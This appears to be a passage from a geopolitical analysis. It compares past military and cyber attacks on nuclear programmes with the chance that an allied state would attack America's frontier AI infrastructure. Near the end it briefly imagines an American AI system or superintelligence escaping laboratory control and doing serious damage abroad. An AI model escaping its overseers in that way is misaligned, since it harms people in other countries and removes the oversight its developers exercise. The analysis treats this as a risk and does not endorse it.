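| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Earlier wars | None | Reactor destroyed |
| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | At war | Almost none | Damage to an unfinished plant |
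| United States on Iraq, 1991 | At war | Embargo since August 1990 | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
| Israel on Syria's al Kibar reactor, 2007 | Earlier wars | None | Reactor heavily damaged |
| Stuxnet computer worm on Iran's Natanz plant, about 2009–10 | Long hostility | Almost none | About 1,000 centrifuges broken |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Israel and Iran had exchanged strikes in 2024 | Almost none | Estimates of the delay range from months to two years |

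*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests statistically what set these pairs of states apart. Attacks were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly authoritarian, and when their foreign policies diverged. If past violence made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong only about once in 200 tries. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and got the same estimate, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't show that the theory is right.

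Israel's behaviour illustrates the effect of past violence. It bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, which it had fought in several wars, but did not attack Algeria's. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb, but it had never fought a major war with Israel.

Iran provides a later test of the theory. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an Israeli or American attack less likely than the press suggested, partly because neither country had fought an open war with Iran. Israel and Iran fired directly at each other for the first time in April 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites 14 months later. This sequence supports the theory, although the forecast eventually failed. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, fits the theory less well because it suggests that a government will try secret sabotage of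 an enemy before the two have fought openly.

The working-paper version of the study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers who felt seriously threatened. Individual cases are more mixed. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The study also covered only targets without nuclear weapons, and a middle power that attacked the United States would have far more to fear than the attackers in those cases.

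### What the attacks achieved

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq then started a secret weapons programme, whose size outsiders discovered only after the 1991 war. The attack had looked like a complete success, partly because France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. The Belfer Center warns that an attack can lead a country to pursue its programme in secret and give the rest of the world a false sense of security.

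Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced the broken machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. In June 2025 American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan after nine days of Israeli attacks. Iran then stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

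Some attackers have gone after people instead of buildings. Researchers at Georgia Tech found at least four countries that had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. AI researchers could be targets too, since they are harder to replace than chips.

An attack on American AI would probably delay it less than Israel's attacks delayed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, since Israel had to destroy only one building in each country.

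### How often the attacker was an economic partner

None of the attackers in the table was a significant trading partner of its target at the time. The nearest exception is the United States, which bought large amounts of Iraqi oil until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An embargo ended that trade five months before the bombing began.

Attacks that were considered but not carried out follow a similar pattern. The United States had a complete trade embargo on China when President Kennedy considered attacking its nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union had once been China's largest trading partner and had helped to start its nuclear programme. But that partnership had ended years before the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, and trade between them had fallen from about $2 billion in 1959 to almost nothing.

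In past attacks on nuclear reactors, the target's real economic partners were mostly its suppliers. France built Iraq's Osirak reactor, a West German company was building Iran's at Bushehr, and North Korea helped Syria build its own. None of these countries bombed the reactor it had helped to build. When France became uneasy about Iraq, it stopped supplying the country. Cutting off supplies is also the easiest option for a country that makes parts for AI chips.

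States rarely trade much with their enemies, so hostility could explain both the lack of trade and the attacks. The record therefore doesn't prove that trade prevented attacks, but it does suggest that a break between partners tends to come well before an attack and that others would probably notice the break.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten Britain even if the two countries were friends. A British bomb did not threaten the United States, and Fuhrmann calls an American attack on British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s unthinkable.

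### What would have to coincide

For a partner to attack the leader's AI, five things would probably have to be true together.

| Condition | Sign to watch for | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It expects grave harm from the leader or from the leader's AI | A cut-off lasting months, a demand for territory, or an official claim that the AI threatens its survival | Partly present: the June cut-off lasted 18 days, and Washington has threatened to take Greenland |
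| The partnership has already broken down | Notice to leave a defence treaty, closed bases, armed clashes | Absent among treaty allies |
| It has no better alternative | China stops releasing open models, and middle powers fail to organise | Absent: open models are about four months behind, though Chinese chips are scarce |
| An attack could cause a lasting delay | Frontier training concentrated in a few reachable sites, with no new chips arriving | Absent: most sites are in the United States and chips keep coming |
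| It can bear the retaliation, or thinks it has nothing left to lose | A new protector, or secret approaches to other states for help | Absent among the main chip suppliers, although some allies are looking for second guarantors |

States planning to attack nuclear sites have often looked for partners. Israel approached Iran about Iraq's sites in 1977, the Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa's, and India wanted to attack Pakistan's jointly with Israel. A middle power planning to attack American data centres would need help even more, and each government it asked could warn Washington.

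Iran met most of these conditions when it struck Amazon's data centres, but it was never a partner.

The five conditions are linked. A government that had left its alliance with the United States would fear Washington more, lose less by attacking and have longer to prepare. If each condition had a 20% chance of being true in a given future year and they were independent, all five would coincide about once in 3,000 years. If a break with the United States had a 20% chance, and each of the other four conditions had a 60% chance given that the earlier ones were true, all five would coincide about once in 40 years.

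An accident could undermine cooperation faster than any dispute over chips or tariffs. If an American AI system escaped control and did serious damage abroad, a friendly government might within days come to expect grave harm and feel that it had nothing left to lose, even with its alliance still intact. The nuclear record contains no such case. The government's decision on whether to attack might then depend on whether it first heard about the accident from Washington or from its own spies, and on whether anyone could show that the system was back under control.
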